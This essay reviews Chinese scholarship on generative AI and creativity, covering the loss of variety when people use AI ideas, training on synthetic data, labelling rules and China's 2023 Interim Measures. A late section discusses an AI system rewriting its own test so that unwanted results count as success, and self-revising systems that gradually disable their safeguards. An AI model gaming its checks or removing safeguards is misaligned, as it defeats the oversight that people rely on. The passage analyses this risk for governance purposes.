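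"Average" is the wrong word, because Duan and Yu themselves cite tests on which the best models score among the top 1 per cent of people. They describe something closer to a pool, which contains the work of the best people along with everyone else's. The choice of word matters because "average" suggests mediocrity, while the real danger is that everyone draws the same thing from the pool.

They warn that AI's quick, fluent suggestions could restrict people's imagination from the start and make their thinking rigid. They also say that AI will help individuals create more efficiently, but that the group's creativity is bound to fall as more people use it.

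Doshi and Hauser tested both points. They turned each story into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two stories with embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = 100 × (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Stories by writers who could ask for one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in their group than stories by people writing alone were to theirs. For writers who could ask for up to five ideas, the difference was 0.72 points. The scores of people writing alone covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the shift is about a tenth of that range. The stories in both AI groups were also about 5 per cent closer to the AI's ideas, so the early suggestions influenced what people wrote. Readers nonetheless rated these stories as more creative.

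This is good evidence that AI can narrow a group's work, but Duan and Yu could well have got the idea from the same experiment. Doshi and Hauser posted a working paper on it in August 2023, about seven months before Duan and Yu submitted their paper. Duan and Yu do not list the experiment among their references, but both pairs describe AI ideas as a "springboard" and compare the possible storylines to a tree.

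"Bound to fall" is too strong. The experiment compares a group in which nobody had AI with groups in which nearly nine in ten people used it, all with the same model. It provides little evidence about what happens when people use different models and write their own prompts. Hauser and Doshi were more careful in the University of Exeter's press release, *AI found to boost individual creativity*, where they write that wider use "may" reduce collective novelty further. They compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group ends up with less variety.

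Duan and Yu's phrase "group creativity" also does not distinguish variety from quality. With AI, the group wrote stories that were better on average but less varied. This helps an editor who needs one good story but may not help someone reading the whole anthology.

### Training on synthetic content

The loss of variety could get worse if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Duan and Yu report the worry that AI's creativity will gradually decline as more synthetic content enters the training data.

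A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose that an unusual turn of phrase makes up a fraction *p* of a model's output, and that a new model learns only from *n* samples of this output. The chance that the phrase does not occur in the samples at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this is about 37 per cent. Common phrases nearly always survive, but rare ones often disappear. If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, a lost phrase never comes back, and each further generation may lose more.

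Real developers do not have to train this way. New human writing can bring rare things back, and people filter AI outputs because they tend to publish the ones they like. But Doshi and Hauser's result is a reason not to rely too much on human writing, because people who use AI ideas drift towards them. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a proof that a computer has checked adds something true to the training data, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

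Duan and Yu answer the worry by saying that people can learn to use the new method of creation to reach a higher level. This hope about users does not explain how the data would keep its variety.

Scholars also need a way to check knowledge that people and models produce together. The Fudan philosopher Wang Jinlin (2025) argues in *“生成式理性”* that reading the finished text is no longer enough, since a model can produce plausible text on anything. He argues that reviewers should also be able to trace how a claim came about and which sources it rests on, and asks whether journals should require authors to disclose the models, prompts and databases they used. This is more specific than anything Duan and Yu say about the new production of knowledge, although a full record of prompts would still not show why a model answered as it did.

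### Lifelong creativity

Duan and Yu propose lifelong education in response to these changes. They want creativity and humanistic literacy in science and technology (科技人文素养) to develop together, like the strands of a double helix. Scientific and technical literacy helps people understand facts and how a technology works. Humanistic literacy helps them judge what the technology is for and where it should stop. Without humanistic literacy, they say, creation can lose its direction and even harm people.

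On the technical side, they want people to learn statistical and probabilistic thinking, correlation, the methods of computational linguistics, and the attention mechanism, which is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others around it. They also advise people to get to know the AI they work with as they would a colleague, by learning what it does well, what it can do alone, what needs supervision and what it does terribly.

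The proposal centres on judgment, which they call the soul of lifelong creativity. Following Brian Cantwell Smith, they define it as a reliable and fair way of thinking that stays true to the real world. They argue that people will need more of it as AI makes more of the important decisions.

Duan and Yu discuss Kaufman and Beghetto's "Four C" model of creativity, which runs from a learner's small personal insights, through everyday and professional creativity, to work that changes a field. People have to go through these stages, but Duan and Yu think AI gets the potential for all of them at once. They do not address the problem that if AI does the beginner's work, beginners may never get the practice that builds expert judgment. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the less creative writers matched the more creative ones when they had five AI ideas, but nobody tested whether they could write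 a better story afterwards without AI ideas.

### Xu Yingjin's maps of knowledge

Xu Yingjin argues more narrowly that researchers need to get better at organising broad maps of knowledge (知识图谱), which show the parts of a field and how they are related. He considers this a weakness of Chinese science education and expects ChatGPT to force China to change how it trains scholars.

Xu gives the example of a motorcycle mechanic who knows that the cylinder belongs to the engine's power structure and not to its lubrication system. If a part for the cylinder has not arrived, the mechanic can therefore switch to the lubrication halfway through without getting lost. Xu thinks ChatGPT is more like a tribal chief who has watched someone assemble a motorcycle thousands of times and can copy every step, but dares not change the order.

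People also use a map to decide what to leave out. Xu reports a test by the computational biologist Sun Siqi, who told ChatGPT that a company had made 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, then asked how much it had made this year. ChatGPT answered once that the company had lost 2 million and once that it had made 8 million. Both times it failed to leave out last year's loss, which was irrelevant to the question.

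Sun also had better results. He asked ChatGPT about AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, and it correctly named several weaknesses. Sun then proposed extending the program to RNA, and ChatGPT worked out what this would require, much as human scientists had. Xu concludes that people should redraw the map and let the machine fill in the details. He says a researcher needs expert knowledge of the field to do this, and must check new information in several ways, pick out the important points from long answers and find mistakes in code.

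The AI results in mathematics in autumn 2026 showed that Xu was wrong to think such systems could not produce real innovation in research. But his division of labour describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis rather well, since Levent Alpöge set the direction and Claude did most of the later work.

Xu's proposal is easier to apply in teaching than Duan and Yu's. A teacher can ask students to draw the structure of a subject or identify the irrelevant facts in a problem, and then mark their answers. Duan and Yu do not say what schools should teach at which age, what they should drop to make room, or how to tell whether a student's judgment has improved. But Xu is writing about researchers, and his conditions for using ChatGPT safely assume expertise that schoolchildren do not have.

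Wang describes a method that could connect the two. Robert Smithson and Adam Zweber had philosophy students hold a dialogue with a language model and criticise its answers, instead of letting it write their essays. After several terms, they found that carefully guided students became better at critical thinking. The method lets people who are not yet experts practise judgment, but it needs an expert teacher.

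An employer would learn more from the field experiments than from either proposal. Ni and colleagues advise managers to measure both whether customers are happy and whether their problems are solved, and not to introduce the same tool in the same way for everyone. Duan and Yu give similar advice, to learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses, but a manager who followed it might still not have guessed that the best staff would suffer.

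### The plasticity of human intelligence

In his September 2024 article, Duan describes generative AI as a synthetic intelligence made from human data, and as a mirror in which people can see their own intelligence. He argues that thinkers in the humanities should give both kinds of intelligence more room for imagination and ask how to increase the plasticity of human intelligence (its capacity to be reshaped), instead of only fearing that AI will harm people or imprison human nature.

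Duan and Yu had applied the word to technology a few months earlier, when they hoped that philosophical and ethical reflection would make innovation more plastic. In September it referred to people, who now had to change.

Plasticity is not good in itself, however. Stiegler's art lovers were plastic when they became consumers, and so is a clerk who learns to stop judging applicants. Duan needs to say which changes would count as improvements. Humanistic literacy could supply the standard, since it concerns the purposes of technology, but then it has to come before plasticity and guide it.

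In the same issue of the journal, Yan Hongxiu's more cautious *论通用人工智能之“通”* (2024) argues that intelligence has to be understood as a whole, including common sense and human beings' biological nature, and that people should remain alert to the dehumanising side of technology. Duan does not rule this out, since he objects only to doing nothing but worrying. The two differ mainly in emphasis, and Yan's helps to fill the gap in Duan's argument by suggesting what people should keep.

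### Whether human judgment will remain an advantage

In another article in that issue, *通用人工智能的现实困境*, Liu Wei (2024) gives a reason to think that people will keep an advantage. He argues that AI essentially only performs formal calculations in closed environments, while people can pursue their intentions flexibly in open ones. The mathematical proofs do not refute him, because a proof checker is about as closed as an environment can be.

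Other evidence suggests that people are still needed to choose. Wang cites an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had proposed them. The reviewers found the model's ideas more novel but somewhat less feasible. In the Yang–Mills case, it took human experts to notice that OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak.

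But these facts are about particular systems and don't show that the advantage will last. Duan and Yu do not claim that it will, and they think it will not be hard to let AI create by itself once people have dealt with the ethical risks. They also borrow the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea that future machines might look back on humans as go-betweens who passed information between machines.

So it is risky to recommend judgment as job security. Duan and Yu's better argument for judgment is that society should choose how people develop their creativity, rather than leave it to technology. Even if AI came to judge better than people in most fields, people would still need judgment to choose which decisions to hand over to it.

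## Content authenticity, ethical risk and China's 2023 rules

Duan and Yu write that generative AI combines concepts and forms precisely and creatively but also makes up a great deal, so people find it harder to tell whether its content is authentic.

This needs some explanation, because people have always written false things. Probably the difficulty is that readers treat good writing as a sign of care. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 per cent of reliable texts are well written but only 20 per cent of unreliable ones. A reader who starts with even odds that a text is reliable can then update them with Bayes' theorem:

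odds of reliability = 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4

Odds of four to one mean the reader should be 80 per cent confident that a well-written text is reliable. If language models raise the share of unreliable texts that are well written to 80 per cent, the same as for reliable texts, the ratio falls to 1 and good writing is no longer evidence of reliability.

Readers also can no longer trace a claim to its source. Duan and Yu note, in connection with copyright disputes, that a model trains on so many works that nobody can tell which ones it drew on. They take this as a hint that human originality also comes from things people have absorbed and forgotten. But a historian who has forgotten where a claim came from can at least look for the source before publishing. Some chatbots now search the web and link to pages, which helps readers who open the links.

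Duan and Yu also list hallucination among the weaknesses of AI that people can help overcome. This is in tension with their point about authenticity, since people become less able to help as false content becomes harder to recognise. When a chatbot invented eight experts, *Xinmin Weekly* exposed them only because its staff contacted the universities, and this checking took far longer than the chatbot had taken to produce the false information.

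The Chinese word they use, 真实性, can mean that content is true or that it really comes from where it seems to come from. A speech that a politician really gave may be full of falsehoods, and an AI-generated picture may accurately show how a machine works. Chinese regulators have dealt with truth and origin through different rules.

### Bias, privacy and responsibility

Duan discussed the ethics of generative AI at a Tencent Research Institute forum on 9 January 2023, before China had drafted any rules for it. Pekingnology's *The Future of AIGC & ChatGPT* (2023) translates the forum into English. Other speakers discussed false content. The data scientist Wu Baoyuan raised the problem of ChatGPT's plausible-sounding errors, and the computer scientist Yao Xin warned that mistakes could become permanent if models learn from the output of earlier models.

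Duan discussed copyright, privacy and bias. He argued that search engines and online platforms had turned the world into data, and that generative AI was now making new content out of this data. He called this "second-order datafication" and thought it would need new social agreements about acceptable behaviour. Privacy is one example, though not one he gave. Older privacy rules mostly concern who may collect and share facts about a person, but a model can also harm someone without leaking anything, by inventing a crime and attributing it to them.

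On bias, Duan said toxic data reflects the toxicity of real life. He thought generative AI could expose prejudice and so help society reduce it, but he rejected the idea of purifying data completely, because there is no definite standard for what is clean.

He was right about the standard, but a model can also make a bias worse than it is in real life. If 70 per cent of the nurses in its training text are women, a model that always chooses the most probable word will describe every nurse as a woman. Developers can measure and correct this exaggeration without agreeing on what a perfectly clean dataset would look like.

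Duan wanted regulators, managers, scholars and companies to work out a predictable form of governance together. He also wanted a protected space for innovation, and argued that society accepts a technology only when people consider its ethical and legal problems from the beginning. His proposal leaves open who should answer for a particular harm. Yan Hongxiu and Yang Yingyu, whose article appeared in the same special issue as Duan and Yu's, argue that discussions of generative AI have long overlooked the ethics of users. Their point matters here because someone who requests a fake photograph and posts it is more than a consumer of a company's product.

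### Machines that change their own rules

Duan and Yu see the greatest risk further in the future, in AI that can make and change rules. They regard this ability as a form of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and write that it could be the tipping point for an "intelligence explosion" on the way to general AI. An intelligence explosion usually means AI improving itself faster and faster. They say the ability to make and change rules would also raise the potential risk to an unprecedented level.

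The idea is too broad, because programs have long been able to change their own rules. Margaret Boden's example was the genetic algorithm, which makes many random variants of a program, keeps those that do best on a test and repeats the process. The programmer still sets the test. A system that could also rewrite the test would be much more worrying, since it could come to count a result nobody wanted as a success. Duan and Yu do not distinguish between changing the rules and changing the test.

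They sound far more relaxed when they say that autonomous creation will not be hard once people have screened out the ethical risks.

These statements are compatible if "autonomously" means only that AI chooses its own subjects. A system could decide to write a poem about rain without being able to change its safeguards. But since Duan and Yu say that people must set AI's goals and values for now, they seem to expect an autonomous system to set its own. In that case, the risks are hardest to screen out in the kind of system they describe, because it can change after people have checked it.

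A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that every time the system revises its rules there is an independent chance *q* that it disables a certain safeguard. The chance that the safeguard survives *n* revisions is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 per cent, the safeguard has only about an even chance of surviving 70 revisions. People would have to keep checking it or make *q* practically zero. Duan and Yu's "not hard" is true only because their condition assumes that the hard part has already been done.

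They then bring in Simondon's idea of people as go-betweens for machines. They add that a future AI might see people as an "adaptive filter" that helped it form and did something the machines needed.

Simondon himself gave people a larger role in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), where he compared a person among machines to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players and interprets each to the others. Duan and Yu's intermediary passes on information but does not obviously direct anything.

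Duan and Yu say their change of perspective is not meant to make anyone hostile to AI, and they conclude that humans and AI cannot do without each other. This does not follow, because if AI needs people only for a function they perform, a machine that performed it better could replace them. Something similar already happens in training, where a reward model scores answers in people's place. People still supply the original rankings, but each ranking helps to score more answers. To show that people will remain necessary, Duan and Yu would have to name something that only people can contribute.

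### Zeng Yi's case for a pause

Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought the danger was much closer. He signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

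Zeng explained his reasons in an interview with Wenhui Daily on 12 May. He said large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were rushing to build them, he said, and few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. He admitted that six months would not be long enough to understand the risks and guard against them, but thought a pause would be much better than no preparation.

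Zeng's fears did not depend on AI being very intelligent. He called current systems information-processing tools that only look intelligent and have no real understanding. He argued that they have no concept of "I", so they cannot tell themselves from others or feel empathy. He feared that people would let them make decisions anyway, although a tool cannot bear responsibility for what it decides. He also warned that synthetic falsehoods were destroying social trust, because people could no longer rely on what they saw and heard.

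Zeng thought less of AI's abilities than Duan and Yu do, yet he was more alarmed. Duan and Yu credit generative AI with real creativity but link the gravest risk to an ability it may acquire later. Zeng was worried about what people were already doing with weaker systems. The two views are compatible, and Zeng's has the practical advantage that people can act on it without first settling whether AI is intelligent.

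They also differ over the remedy. Zeng wanted developers to pause, and wanted ethical frameworks, laws, testing and technical safeguards to keep pace with each advance. He also thought people should be free not to use AI. In January, before the letter existed, Duan had proposed developing the rules and the technology together. His paper with Yu does not discuss the letter, so his opinion of the pause remains unknown.

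Duan's approach faces what Liang Zheng, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, calls the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it arrives, and afterwards it is often too late or too expensive to change it. Liang was fairly optimistic, because people had made cars safer over time by adding brakes, inspections and eventually airbags. But he conceded that AI was moving unusually fast. A pause would address the speed directly, but it would achieve little if developers learned nothing before resuming.

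Despite their disagreement, the two men served together on the World Internet Conference's working group. The group's November 2023 report covered bias, leaks of private data and hallucination, according to the newspaper Global Times. It also covered deeper risks, including people's growing dependence on AI for thinking and a wider development gap between societies.

### The Interim Measures

China regulated generative AI services offered to the public instead of pausing research. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. On 13 July, it and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August.

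The rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. In *平衡与发展*, the law firm Han Kun (2023) welcomed the exemption because it reduced the legal burden on developers and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally. The exemption, which covers even a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory, is also the greatest difference between the rules and the open letter, whose signatories wanted to restrict training itself.

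Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "socialist core values". It bans content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or damages the national image, as well as "false and harmful information" that other laws prohibit. An invented professor is false information, but the ban does not clearly cover such mistakes when they are harmless. Providers must also take effective steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms.

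The regulators relaxed several of the draft's most demanding duties:

| Duty | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate, and providers must take measures to prevent false information | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, according to the type of service |
| Quality of training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
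| Unlawful output | Providers must retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |

In *新法速递*, Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun compared the versions and found the final duties more restrained and more encouraging to the industry. In legal terms, the main change was from a duty of result, which requires achieving a promised outcome, to a duty of means, which requires only proper efforts to achieve it.

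The draft's duty of result was unrealistic because a language model has no reliable test of truth. Applied strictly, it would have made almost every chatbot unlawful. The final duty is achievable but hard to enforce, because any reduction in false answers counts as an improvement in accuracy, however many remain. Duties about training data don't guarantee true answers either, since a model can combine true statements into a false one.

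Liang had argued in May for stricter control of generative AI in high-risk fields and lighter rules for office work and entertainment. The final version of the Measures includes the principle of supervising services by type and level of risk. Duan is not known to have published any comment on them.

The legal scholar Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径*, thinks the regulators started from an outdated idea of AI. He argues that risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency suited older, single-purpose systems. A large model is general-purpose, can show abilities its developers did not plan, and often reaches the public through other companies' applications.

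His objection to risk grading is persuasive. The same model may write a birthday poem and then advise someone on a drug dose, so regulators cannot give it a single permanent grade. It is less clear that the rules overlook the chain of companies, because the Measures count those who offer a model through a programming interface as providers. But that definition does not settle how the developer and the application company should share the blame when a model gives dangerous advice.

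Another article, *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, criticises some of the provisions and recommends wider lawful use of publicly available copyrighted and personal data, on the grounds that a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training set. Wider use could reduce errors caused by missing knowledge, but it would also make Duan's worries about copyright and privacy more pressing.

### Labelling AI-generated content

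The Interim Measures required providers to label generated pictures and videos as specified in earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technologies such as deepfakes. In March 2025 regulators issued fuller rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), which took effect on 1 September that year.

These require two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and identifies the service that produced the content. Online platforms must check the metadata and tell users when it shows that content came from AI. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform detects signs of AI without either of these, it marks the content as suspected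 to be AI-generated.

Zhang Weiqiang, who worked on AI governance at the security company RealAI, told Wenhui Daily in 2023 that generative AI would not be so frightening if people could identify its output and inform the public. This is true when the only concern is where the content came from. At the Tencent forum, Duan described an artist who trained an AI on her childhood diary and talked to a version of her younger self. She knew she was talking to an AI, and Duan thought the conversation had helped her. Someone could use the same imitation for fraud by sending it to her family without a label.

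Labeling content as AI-generated does not show whether it is true. The staff of *Xinmin Weekly* knew that a chatbot had written their list of experts, but they still had to check it. Labels could also mislead readers into assuming that everything without one is genuine, even though people can remove metadata or use tools that never add it.

The label "AI-generated" also poorly describes the work of Duan and Yu's "centaur", such as a paragraph that a person writes from an AI's idea and the AI then polishes. As more people work this way, readers will learn less from the label about how far a person vouches for a text. They will need to know who takes responsibility for it, which they can learn better from a named author than from metadata.

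### Duan's later work on risk

In *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, Duan (2025) argues that the ethical risks of AI and the life sciences are structural, because new technology changes the whole system of people, institutions and machines around it. For example, if every student uses the same chatbot, schools may change what they teach even though the chatbot works properly.

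He also treats ethical norms and perceptions of risk as working assumptions that the groups concerned continually update. This continues his view from January 2023 that society has to learn what is acceptable over time. It conflicts with the 2024 paper's suggestion that people could screen out the ethical risks and then let AI create by itself, because the screening can't be finished if the norms keep changing. The later position, continual updating, is better, especially for systems that might change their own rules.

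Duan recommends ethical boundaries for research, suitable ethical and legal thresholds, open governance, better public understanding of the ethics of technology, and proportionality, which means that restrictions should match the risk. A boundary on research could in principle cover laboratory work, to which the Interim Measures do not apply. However, the proposals are hard to combine. Regulators need some estimate of the harm to judge whether a restriction is proportionate, and they have very little evidence about the deepest risks. A fixed boundary is most useful for those risks, but somebody has to decide where to draw it before the evidence is available.

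Duan was only an adviser to the 2026 Fudan University report on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and its conclusions are those of its twelve authors. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the assumptions that AI develops continuously, that it can be sorted into levels and that it is an instrument. They borrow the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea of "spheres", the shared spaces in which people live, and argue that humans and AI are forming a new one. On this view, the risks are now tensions within the human-AI relationship rather than shocks from outside.

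Their remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Software would monitor ethical friction and suspend any conflict. People would then deliberate on it using a four-valued logic, which in its usual form allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither. A system could then record that two principles clash without having to choose between them. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026) adds that an ethics committee with members from different groups would ensure people kept the final decision.

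Under the plan, the committee learns of a conflict only if the machine detects it. Yang and colleagues also propose an "Ethicist AI" to draw up the contracts, with one part for perceiving values, another for arbitrating conflicts and a loop for correcting itself. If that loop can change the standards by which the system recognises a conflict, it will be the part that most needs outside supervision, because Duan and Yu associated the ability to change rules with unprecedented risk.
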